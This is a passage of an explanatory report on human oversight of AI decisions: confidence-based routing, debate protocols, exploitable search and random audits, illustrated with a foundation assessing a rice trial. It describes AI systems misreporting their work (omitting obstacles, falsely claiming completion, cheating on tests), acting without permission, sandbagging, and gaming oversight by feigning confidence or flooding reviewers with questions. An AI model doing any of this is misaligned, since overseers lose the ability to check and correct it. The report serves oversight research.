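Low confidence is only a rough guide to where people can help, because an AI may be unsure about something that hardly affects the decision or that people don't know either. The rule Tan and colleagues tested on peer review deals with both problems by multiplying the square of an opinion's effect on the final score by the variation in human opinions that the AI's scores don't predict.

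The size of the AI's errors therefore matters less than one might expect. Suppose the foundation compares the AI's past scores with those of its reviewers, on a ten-point scale, and gets these invented figures:

| Aspect | The AI's scores | Effect on final score | Unpredicted variation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Always two points too high | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Match between station and farms | Nearly the same for every plan | 0.4 | 4 | 0.64 |
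| Clarity of writing | Unrelated to people's scores | 0.05 | 4 | 0.01 |

The AI is badly wrong about budgets, but the foundation can correct this by subtracting two points. It is no help in judging clarity, but clarity barely matters. The reviewers should spend their time on how well the station matches the farms, however confident the AI is about it.

On the old conference reviews, three aspects chosen by this rule did as well as all ten, but some plausible alternative rules did much worse. When only two aspects could be chosen, picking those on which the AI and people were likely to disagree most increased the average error by 0.08 to 0.14 points on the ten-point scale. Choosing aspects only by their effect on the final score was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. When only one reviewer was available, the AI's scores combined with that reviewer's opinions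 on two aspects gave better predictions than the same reviewer's opinions on all ten.

Tan and colleagues also tried choosing the aspects for each paper based on the AI's scores for that paper. In this test, with two or three aspects, this increased the error by 0.010 to 0.028 points compared with the simple rule.

The rule is harder to fool than a confidence score because it learns from cases in which people judged everything. If the AI rates every site 8 out of 10 while reviewers' ratings range from 2 to 9, the records will show that its ratings don't predict theirs. But the rule can learn only from problems that appear in those records, and only the AI assesses the aspects the rule doesn't select. Tan and colleagues warn that an AI tends to repeat its errors across cases, whereas different reviewers tend to make different mistakes.

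### Confident mistakes

The DeepMind experiment had no such protection, since the AI's confidence alone determined which sentences went to people. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of sentences:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62, AI's answer stands | 1,513 | 125 |
| Confidence 0.62 or lower, people decide | 169 | 111 |

People had no chance to correct 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes. Better reviewers, evidence and wording could improve results only for the sentences in the bottom row.

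*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy of the whole system as *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*, where *c* is the share of cases in which the AI's answer stands, *a* is the AI's accuracy on those cases and *h* is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. For the fact-checker this is 0.854 × 0.924 + 0.146 × 0.713, or 89.3%. Even if the reviewers had made no mistakes (*h* = 1), the total would have been only 93.5%.

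The same formula explains why two equally accurate AIs can need different amounts of supervision. Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. For the whole system to reach 76% accuracy, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The method lets users assume a value for *h* instead of measuring it, but the fact-checking results suggest caution, since even a majority vote was wrong on more than a quarter of the sentences that people received.

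An AI can make many confident mistakes even if its confidence is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. The fact-checker was fairly well calibrated. It was wrong on only 7.6% of the 1,638 sentences above the threshold, but that is still about 124 mistakes.

On some tasks, an AI's confidence doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-5-mini's answers with those of people recruited online. Routing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. On tasks that involved reading a transcript and deciding whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, GPT-5-mini was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. In one set of these tasks, in which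 some assistants had secretly sabotaged their work, it was confidently wrong about 40% of the time.

Overseers can correct for an AI that is merely overconfident, for example by treating a confidence of 0.9 as 0.7. This doesn't work when the AI is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, because any adjustment changes both by the same amount. The sabotage transcripts were also among the tasks where people could have helped most. They noticed patterns familiar from everyday fraud, whereas the AI was better at noticing small departures from instructions.

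A larger study with newer models found a similar problem. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gathered 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. People were right and Anthropic's Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of them, so routing perfectly between their answers would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best routing rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. Routing by the content of the question caught more of the AI's mistakes than routing by the AI's consistency, but it also replaced more of the AI's correct answers with wrong human ones.

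DeepMind's gain was real, but it will not necessarily carry over to other tasks, because it depended on a reliable confidence measure and on people who outperformed the AI where its confidence was low.

### Missing questions within a case

The problem can be worse when the AI also decides how to divide a question. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, ask people to answer those on which its confidence was below 0.8, and then combine all the answers. This helped with some factual questions but failed on all 17 transcripts in the test set where the question was about suspicious behavior. GPT-5-mini had created subtasks about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. People could have correctly answered every subtask they received without changing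 the result.

The foundation's AI could miss the drainage question in the same way. It might be unsure about the number of plots and the third year's budget, and send both to people. But if it never put the difference between the station and the farms in the tree, that question would have no confidence score to flag it.

Shi and colleagues tried to keep the subtasks relevant by having the model explain how each one related to the overall goal. On questions about different cultures, however, the AI filled in 96% of the answers itself, so people mostly reviewed its work. Across all the tasks, people who used this method were right on 21.8% of the items that Gemini got wrong on its own, compared with 36.2% for people without help. People who saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. The researchers caution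 that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the difference. If it did, sending people more cases would be of limited use, because they would tend to repeat the AI's mistakes.

### Feigned confidence

None of these experiments involved an AI that was trying to keep cases away from people. Because the researchers measured confidence by agreement between the AI's runs, such an AI could easily exploit the fact-checker's rule by giving the same false verdict in every run, which would make its confidence 1. If it did this for twenty sentences that it would otherwise have judged correctly, the accuracy of the combined system would fall by about one percentage point. In ordinary use, where nobody has the correct answers, a drop that small would be very hard to notice.

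Jain and colleagues mention that future AIs may scheme to sabotage the rating process, and give this as a reason to keep people involved. But routing by confidence lets the AI determine when people are involved. If the foundation's AI reports with high confidence that the station is suitable, the agronomist won't see the question, whether the AI is mistaken or pretending. Someone has to review cases in which the AI was confident, for example a random sample, to catch either problem.

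### Too many questions

The foundation could instead let the AI decide a smaller share of the cases and send far more to people. With a threshold of 1, people would see every case, including those where the AI is confident but wrong. But each extra question leaves people less attention for the others, so an AI could also influence the result through the number of questions it sends.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled this for a coding agent that needs permission for risky actions, such as deleting files. The reviewers were simulated, not real people. Each one caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, which Turan called the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, until it reached 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, and varied how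 many went to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore peaked when the system escalated 64% to 72% of the actions. The exact figures mean little outside this model. Turan was the only person who labeled the actions, assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the peak results directly from that assumption. The miss rates are high partly because the AI that scored the risks did badly on these difficult cases.

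In the same model, an attacker could hide a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews and the system escalates 88% of harmless actions. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has done 44 reviews, 19 over capacity, and will miss the malicious action about 40% of the time. If the system escalates only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire.

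There is less direct evidence about real reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval can wear people down until they approve by reflex. At a software company, He and colleagues found a rise in approvals without comment, which would fit this account.

An AI that controls its reported confidence can create this overload by pretending to be unsure about harmless cases. The foundation can protect its reviewers by limiting them to twenty questions per plan. But if it picks the twenty on which the AI reports the least confidence, the AI can still pretend to be unsure about twenty harmless questions and keep the drainage question off the list. The foundation would have to choose some of the twenty another way.

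## Questions that cluster where people err: analyses from the UK AI Security Institute

The researchers at Google DeepMind had the correct answers, so they knew how often people were right about the sentences the AI sent them. The foundation has no such answers for the rice trial, so it can only look at how well its reviewers have done on other questions and hope they do about as well on these twenty. In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, analysed why a good general record may not be enough and proposed a change to the rules of debate that might help.

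### A good record on the wrong questions

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving starts from a procedure, M, that would give a safe answer but would take too much work to run. For the rice trial, M might put all 1,000 leaves to reviewers and combine their answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of M that debate replaces, which would develop every possible argument and counterargument and get a human judgment, or a prediction of one, at the end of every branch. A debate follows only one branch, in the hope that two strong debaters will reach the verdict M would have reached.

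M treats the reviewers as a human oracle, H, a function that takes a question *x* and returns an answer but not the reasoning behind it. Because people vary, H(*x*) is a set of probabilities, such as 80% yes and 20% no. M can cancel out random mistakes by asking several people, but it can avoid a systematic human error only by reaching its conclusion through different questions.

That is difficult because nobody has a full list of the questions people get wrong. Irving therefore assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. He wants an assumption about people that is plausible in advance, that experiments can test, and that theorists can build a protocol on.

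How much safety this provides depends on whether μ is the natural distribution, the mix of questions people ordinarily meet, or the induced distribution, the mix that reaches them once training has taught the debaters to win. Suppose agronomists get 1% of ordinary questions wrong, and all their mistakes are about whether results from one soil apply to another. A debater defending a bad plan loses when the debate ends on a question about the number of plots and wins when it ends on one about soils, so training makes more and more debates end on soils. The agronomists still get 99% of ordinary questions right, but they now get most of the debates wrong.

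If no question is more than *k* times as common in debates as in ordinary work, the reviewers' error rate in debates is at most *k* × ε, where ε is their error rate in ordinary work. If ε is 1%, this limit is 5% when *k* is 5 and 100% when *k* is 100, at which point the reviewers' good record guarantees nothing. A foundation that relies on that record is assuming that *k* is small, but an AI that chooses the questions can make it very large.

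The foundation could instead measure errors against the induced distribution, which is the mix of questions that trained debaters send to people. This is more practical because developers can see those questions, whereas they may not know what people ordinarily get asked. But somebody still has to establish that people answer those questions correctly, and the mix may change whenever the debaters are trained further. Irving points out that the limit on errors is an assumption in both cases.

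Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of any argument that debate makes an AI safe. They limit their own argument to technical questions about AI research and leave out value judgments, partly because they expect people to be less biased on technical questions. They also suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge.

### Letting the critic overwrite answers

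Irving's proposal is a version of that idea. One AI, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to stop her. Bob may pick any class of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of those drawn from μ. Whenever the debate puts a question from that class to people, he may replace their answer with any other.

Bob can use this power dishonestly, and the rule allows for that. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob could have picked exactly those questions as his class. An argument that succeeds whatever class he picks, and whatever answers he writes in, would therefore also succeed if he corrected all the real mistakes. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

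Suppose ε is 2%, and Alice wants to show that the new rice will not crossbreed with wild rice near the station. Any one of three facts would prove it: the two plants produce no fertile seed together, no wild rice grows within reach of the pollen, or the plants flower in different months. Suppose all three are true, and each kind of question makes up 1% of the questions agronomists ordinarily get.

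| Alice's evidence | Questions Bob must overwrite to beat her | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lack of fertile seed | 1% | Bob wins |
| All three facts, from separate sources | 3% | Alice wins |
| All three facts, from one survey whose reliability people must judge | 0.1% | Bob wins |

In the last row, Bob ignores the facts and overwrites the answer to "Is this survey reliable?", a kind of question that agronomists seldom get. Alice seems to have three independent lines of evidence but has only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues face a similar difficulty in prover-estimator debate. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that their method for making arguments stable takes a majority vote over pieces of evidence that are supposed to be independent, and that they acknowledge nobody can verify this independence by querying the oracle.

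Alice's protection depends on how large a share of μ her evidence covers, not on how many separate answers it includes. A thousand answers about soil chemistry won't help her if people meet such questions so rarely that all thousand fit within Bob's 2%.

This makes the choice of μ a trade-off. If μ is the natural distribution, Bob can overwrite every answer in a small, strange region, so Alice can't win by steering the debate there. But she also loses if her claim is true and only strange questions can settle it. If μ is the induced distribution, the strange questions are common and Bob can overwrite only a few of them. Alice has a better chance of proving a true claim, but the foundation depends on people being right about at least 98% of the questions that trained debaters send them.

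When Alice loses, the foundation learns only that she could not establish her claim robustly, not that the rice *will* crossbreed. It could hold another debate in which Alice defends the opposite claim, but she might lose that one too, leaving the foundation with no answer.

### A frozen copy of the critic

Bob has to choose his class of questions before the debate. Otherwise he could wait for the answer that hurt him most and overwrite that one, and nobody could tell whether he was staying within his limit. But he cannot write the class down, because a list covering every possible question would be far too long. Irving solves this with the trick behind cross-examination, in which the organizers save a copy of a debater and question it later:

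1. The organizers set the question, such as whether the rice will crossbreed.
2. They save a copy of Bob, which Irving calls Cliff.
3. They draw questions from μ and ask Cliff which ones it would reject, to check that it stays within the limit.
4. The debate begins. Each time a question is about to go to people, the organizers ask Cliff whether to reject it. If Cliff says yes, Bob supplies the answer.

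The organizers restore Cliff from the saved copy before every question, so it cannot adapt its choices to the course of the debate. Alice and Bob are later versions of the same AI, so both can predict what Cliff will do. Checking Cliff takes no reviewer's time. If Cliff rejected 1% of questions, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no rejections. However, the organizers need a way to draw questions from μ, which is difficult if they don't know what people ordinarily get asked.

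The main weakness is that Cliff has to decide without seeing the debate. To protect against a misleading argument about pollen, it must already have worked out which questions about pollen people get wrong. Irving considered building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but the same question can come up on several branches, so the organizers can't simply give each branch its own share of the 2%. He did not know how to fix this. He was also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then protect only against a class of errors simple enough for him to describe, and people's real mistakes may not fit such a class.

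There is little evidence about how any of this would work with people. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a call for research proposals, notes that more recent debate experiments with human participants, such as those of Michael and colleagues, have not used cross-examination. It asks researchers to try it, although a person can't be copied the way an AI can. The overwriting rule is easier to test on people, since an experimenter could alter a small fraction of the judges' answers and see which verdicts change.

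### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, raised two objections under Irving's post. One was that nobody can check ε by experiment if the questions have no known right answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving replied that more resources, such as more time for a team of experts, can sometimes produce better answers. Suppose the foundation draws 500 questions from μ, and a team that spends a week on each disagrees with the ordinary reviewers on 15 of them. If the team is always right, the reviewers' error rate is about 3%. But if the team shares a mistake with the reviewers, the comparison won't reveal it, and the rule exists because of shared mistakes. Irving also noted that the method requires knowing μ, which is hard.

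His other suggestion was for developers to raise ε until the AI stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing" but expected to need something like it for many safety settings. This method gives the strongest protection compatible with useful work, but it doesn't show that the protection is enough. If reviewers are wrong about 4% of questions and the AI becomes useless when ε exceeds 2%, the foundation will settle on a value that leaves at least half of the mistakes uncovered.

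Researchers could also measure people's errors in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. Buhl and colleagues mention this but warn that the results might not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. They add that it is unclear how low the error rate would need to be.

Wei Dai's other objection concerns true claims that depend on very few questions. He imagines replacing the people with an oracle that always correctly answers whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program will stop, and μ gives every program the same weight. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers concern that program, so the rule lets Bob overwrite all the relevant ones. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle, even though the oracle's original answers were correct.

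Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy is, and asked whether Bob chooses his class after seeing the question, which he does in the protocol with Cliff. Irving's reply addressed only how to set ε. The objection seems serious for the foundation, because the drainage of one research station is also a narrow fact that few questions bear on. If the station were a good match for the farms, an honest Alice might be unable to prove it.

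The foundation could respond by choosing a narrower μ that contains only questions about trials of coastal rice. Drainage would then be a common topic, and Bob could not overwrite everything about it. But the foundation would have to assume that its reviewers are right about 98% of these narrower questions, which is a stronger assumption than being right about 98% of questions in general. It would also have to keep the AI from choosing μ, since the AI could pick one that prevents Bob from overwriting the reviewers' worst mistakes.

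Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the model of human error was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and some influences, such as flattery, push their mistakes in a particular direction. A single value of ε doesn't account for either effect. If an AI can wear reviewers down by sending them too many questions, as in Turan's simulation, an error rate measured on rested reviewers won't be accurate for the worn-down reviewers who answer.

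In a later comment, Irving divided the problem into two parts. The full procedure M has to be safe despite small errors, and training for debate has to produce the same result as M. Systematic human bias can ruin M even before debate is involved. His example came from his own field. Many organisations plan to have AIs do safety research under this kind of supervision, and he thinks people in the field are too ready to believe that the latest scheme will work.

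### When the AI does the research

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, examined that plan in 2026. In the version they consider, AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. People and agents then combine the results to estimate the probability that the next AI is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developers release that AI and use it to work on the generation after it.

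Some questions in this research are easy to answer, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. Others have no clear test, and experts may consistently misjudge them. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. They have to test something else, such as whether it answers honestly in an evaluation, and then judge how much the result reveals about what it would do with that chance.

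As Bowkis and colleagues argue, training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's draft reports contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Training might then remove nearly all the obvious errors but few of the subtle ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 4 |
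| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
| Share of all errors that reviewers catch | 74% | 25% |
| Errors that survive review | 26 | 17 |

In these invented figures, training has improved the work, since fewer errors survive. The danger is that people will misjudge how many remain. Suppose the reviewers find five errors after training and still believe they catch 74%. They will estimate that they missed about two, when they actually missed about 17. If they use the report to decide whether an AI is safe to release, they will be far too confident.

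The argument does not depend on the agent scheming, on any mistake being deliberate or on reviewers being careless. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that human researchers make errors nobody notices, and give the example of nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Later experiments and theory corrected them. A mistaken estimate of an AI's safety may not be corrected in time, because developers could release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

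The institute's analyses give other reasons why an agent's errors could be harder to find than a person's. An agent may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might put a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the AI being tested. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read. The developers could ask an agent to pick out the few that matter most, but they would then have to trust its judgment, which is the same problem the foundation has with leaves.

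The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. It cites AI companies' results on impossible coding tasks as signs that the problem has begun. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both models have since been superseded. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the results show that agents produce work that looks better than it is, but not that their remaining errors are mostly ones reviewers would miss.

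Researchers could test that directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. They also suggest having one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Both tests would provide some of the ground truth that Wei Dai said was missing, at least for questions that resemble solved ones.

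### Sound advice that leaves something out

An AI can also steer research without making any error for reviewers to find. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debate over whether a research paper contains false claims might miss a paper whose true claims are misleading. The institute's *Unexploitable search*, the next post in the same series as Irving's, takes up this problem. Its example is a team that asks an AI which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI systematically omits things the team has overlooked.

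The UK AI Security Institute describes an "exploitable search problem". A task often has many acceptable answers, and a reward for good answers doesn't determine which one the AI gives. An AI with its own aim can choose answers that serve that aim and still get nearly the full reward. In programming, for instance, it could always choose correct code that makes a later attack easier.

If the AI chose at random from all the acceptable answers, it could not use the choice for its own ends. Simply rewarding variety doesn't achieve this, because a programming AI could rename its variables every time and keep the same weakness in the code. The institute's researchers therefore propose a game.

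Suppose there are four equally good replies to the foundation's request for advice on the rice trial, and only two mention drainage. Bob secretly labels some of the replies "evil", and Alice then gives one without knowing which he chose. Bob wins if her reply is evil and he can produce an equally good one that isn't. Otherwise Alice wins, so Bob gains nothing by labelling all four evil.

Bob does best by allowing only one reply, chosen at random. If Alice never mentions drainage, he can win every time by allowing only a reply that does. If she gives each of the four replies equally often, she wins at least a quarter of the time whatever he does. Training on this game should therefore teach Alice to spread her replies evenly, so that drainage comes up half the time, without anyone needing to know beforehand that she would have left it out.

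A one in two chance of hearing about a fatal flaw is much better than the one in fifty chance from drawing twenty leaves at random. The foundation can improve on it by asking again. If Alice's replies are independent, the chance that five replies all leave out drainage is 1 in 32. However, the guarantee depends on the assumption that every harmful answer has a harmless one close to it that scores about as well, which the institute's researchers call the symmetric solutions assumption.

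With real AIs, Bob could not consider every possible set of replies, so the researchers suggest that he write a short prompt instead. A reply would count as evil if a language model assigned it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. If the prompt were "Advice that discusses the drainage of the site", replies that ignored drainage would tend to count as evil.

The main objection in the comments, from someone the others call Ryan, was that Bob can just as easily use the opposite prompt, "Advice that ignores the drainage of the site", which makes the replies that mention drainage count as evil. Bob gains by using both prompts, because an Alice who always mentioned drainage would be predictable and would lose. The game would therefore push an AI that had always given honest, complete advice towards leaving something out half the time. Ryan didn't see how to get from "evil" half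 the time to almost never, and thought the proposal failed for this reason.

The reply was that harmful answers are rare among good ones. If 99 of 100 acceptable answers are harmless, an AI that picks evenly at random will give a harmless one 99% of the time. Ryan answered that this requires picking evenly from all the answers, which the short prompts were meant to avoid. The proposal's defender then argued that most prompts have nothing to do with safety, so an honest Alice would mainly have to vary harmless details, while an AI with a hidden aim would struggle to serve it consistently across many tasks. But the defender conceded that ruling out even a single harmful answer would take a very strong assumption, and doubted that this assumption would hold for hidden weaknesses in code.

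The game therefore looks more useful against harm that takes many coordinated choices than against one fatal omission. An AI that wanted to steer a whole research programme towards station trials would have to leave out drainage repeatedly, whereas a single omission is enough to cause harm in the rice plan.

Ryan preferred to have skilled people continue some of the AI's unfinished work and to penalize the AI for departing from what they would probably have done. This would directly discourage strange choices. The defender objected that this approach requires a steady supply of human work and could limit the AI to human ability.

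One commenter also disputed the example itself, arguing that leaving out an overlooked problem is just sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. On this view, if the researchers would recognise the problem once someone pointed it out, they would prefer advice that mentioned it, and training on such preferences would correct the AI. Drainage meets that condition, since any agronomist would understand it at once. But people can prefer the fuller advice only if the AI sometimes gives it. Buhl and colleagues use the term "exploration hacking" for an AI avoiding a behaviour in training so that training cannot reinforce it, and they say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

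The institute's researchers have proposed a test of their game. They would teach a model to write code with security flaws, train it on the game, and check whether the flaws became as rare as they were originally. They said such a result would give them fairly high confidence in the method.

### Obstacles missing from the report

In November 2026, OpenAI found that two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this difference appeared in two tests, while the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

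This kind of omission could mislead the foundation even if every statement in its AI's report were true. If the AI could not open the survey of the coastal farms, it might assess the site anyway. If its report then described the assessment without mentioning the missing survey, the reviewers would have no reason to ask about the farms' soil.

The finding doesn't establish that the models meant to mislead anyone. OpenAI's safety report, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the obstacles as "known", which suggests the models had noticed them. At least three explanations fit the omissions. Training may have rewarded reports that looked complete, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict. The models may simply write shorter reports. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* quotes OpenAI describing Astra as more concise by default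 than earlier models, although neither the article nor OpenAI's guide links this to the omissions. A model may also have left out an obstacle because it expected a person to object.

The success of the extra instructions shows that the models can report obstacles when told to, as one would expect if the omissions were a habit. But a model that was hiding something might also comply with a direct instruction, since refusing would attract attention. It would help more to know which obstacles the models left out. If they mentioned harmless ones and omitted those that would have led a person to stop the work, brevity would be a poor explanation, though a trained habit of pleasing reviewers could still produce that pattern.

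Other results in the safety report make intent harder to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so the true rate of omissions could be higher or lower than the measured rate. Mowshowitz argues that evaluations are becoming more misleading, and that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

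OpenAI had already shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because of the model's poor reporting. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes acted without permission in tests and failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done.

The foundation can act without knowing the motive. It could require every report to list the files the AI could not open, the searches that failed and the steps it skipped. It could then compare that list with a log the AI can't edit. The comparison would expose the missing survey, but it would not help if the AI had never looked for a survey of the farms, because there would be no missing file or failed search to find.

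## Random review of cases the AI did not send to people

A log of failed searches won't show which leaves the AI settled by itself and got wrong. Somebody has to check some of the leaves it settled, and if the AI picks which ones, the foundation is again relying on the AI to decide what people see. The simplest alternative is to choose them at random.

### A coin decides when to ask

Paul Christiano, who helped devise both amplification and debate, described an extreme version in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an undated essay on Arbital. He had the idea by September 2016, when *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) profiled his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight".

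Whenever the system needs a person's feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time. It consults a person only if the coin comes up heads, in which case it supplies the relevant context and records the answer, which may arrive long after the decision. Whether or not it consults anyone, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads.

At this rate, ten million decisions lead to about 100 consultations, so one person can oversee many machines and still spend hours on a choice that a machine made in a second. Christiano thinks a good prediction of such a careful answer could be better than a hurried supervisor's actual answer. He keeps the probability above zero so that people stay in practice and the system has real answers to learn from. He expects a sophisticated AI to need few real answers, just as someone who hears "Please be careful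 with those boxes" doesn't need to see a box dropped to know that the speaker would object.

If the foundation assessed 1,000 plans a year, each with 1,000 leaves, it would consult its reviewers about ten times a year, and the drainage question would have a one in 100,000 chance of reaching anybody. Because consultations are so rare, the rice plan gets a proper assessment only if the AI predicts that an agronomist would object to the site. The coin triggers occasional consultations to make such predictions accurate, not to find the fault in this plan.

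A random draw, rather than the AI, determines which of these cases people judge. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, quotes Christiano's argument for random selection. The draw happens after the system has made its decision, so people might judge any case. If the system can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases people judge and the rest, so an AI that behaves well on the cases people judge must also behave well on the others.

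### What the coin leaves to the AI

The system still supplies the context. Suppose it shows the agronomist the two favourable trials and leaves out the four unfavourable ones. She says yes, as the AI predicted. The slant affects the other 9,999,900 cases as well as the 100 consultations, because in those cases the AI acts on what it predicts a person would say after seeing similar context. According to the Arbital essay, any failure with a strong predictor is either a mistake in prediction or one that would also have happened with a person in charge. Approval from a misled agronomist is a failure of the second kind.

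There may be a remedy, though, because there are so few consultations. The foundation could not afford to have someone independent collect the evidence for ten million decisions, but it could for 100. If the AI's task is to predict what an agronomist would say after an independent search of the literature, hiding trials from her no longer helps it, because it has to predict what she would conclude from all six.

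Wei Dai adds that the AI's prediction must not influence the person's answer, although she may see the question. Random selection does not guarantee this. If she reads the prediction, it could come true because she read it. Recchia and colleagues found that participants grew more confident in an AI's answer after researching it, which suggests that this is a real danger.

He also lists problems that remain even if the answers are independent. The system keeps learning, so it can adjust to new kinds of cases, but it may behave badly until it does. It may predict people only approximately, with errors that matter. Training may also produce a system that pursues something other than accurate predictions.

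A commenter on the same post pointed out that one coin may not be enough if several organisations use such systems. If a second funder's AI has already published a very favourable assessment of the rice, the agronomist may have read it, even if the foundation withholds its own AI's prediction from her. The two AIs could then learn to predict opinions that they had helped to create. The commenter suggested coordinating the random draws so that both systems withhold their assessments in the same cases.

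### Review every flag, and draw lots for the rest

When random review is as rare as in Christiano's scheme, reviewers see almost none of the cases the AI finds concerning. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for use during training that keeps both kinds of review. Its three parties are a solver that answers questions, an auditor that looks for wrong answers, and a judge, who could be a human reviewer.

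1. The solver submits an answer or declines to give one.
2. The auditor reads the answer and flags it if it thinks the answer is wrong.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with probability ρ, the audit rate.

The organizers make the random draw after the answer and the flag are fixed, and hide it from both AIs. Even if the auditor never flags anything, a fraction ρ of the answers reaches the judge. The foundation needs the random draw even more, because its AI decides which of its own answers to escalate and so acts as its own auditor.

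An auditor may stop flagging without any plan to deceive. In a simpler model without the lottery, Agarwal and colleagues let the auditor decide how often to check. Suppose it gains 1 point for catching a bad answer, loses 0.5 for a false alarm and loses 0.1 for each check. If 60% of answers are good, checking earns it 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0 points on average. If more than 60% are good, checking loses points on average, so the auditor learns to stop, and the solver can then go back to giving bad answers. A harsher penalty for the solver reduces how much auditing is needed to keep the two in balance, but it doesn't change the 60%.

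Something similar happened when they trained two copies of a small Qwen coding model, a solver to write programs and an auditor to write tests that would expose bugs. Under one fixed set of rewards, the programs improved, but midway through training the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time. Another version, which kept adjusting the rewards, reduced wrong programs from 62% to 29% of all responses, while the fixed rewards left them near 60%. Part of the drop came from the solver learning to decline problems it would probably have got wrong. Each method was trained only once. Known tests determined whether each program was correct, so the experiments did not test the lottery.

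The lottery guarantees a minimum amount of review, regardless of the auditor's incentives. It also exposes bad answers that the auditor let through, so training can penalize both AIs. Agarwal and colleagues add that the organizers should not record unreviewed answers as correct. Under this rule, the foundation should report that people checked twenty leaves and found no fault, not that 1,000 leaves passed.

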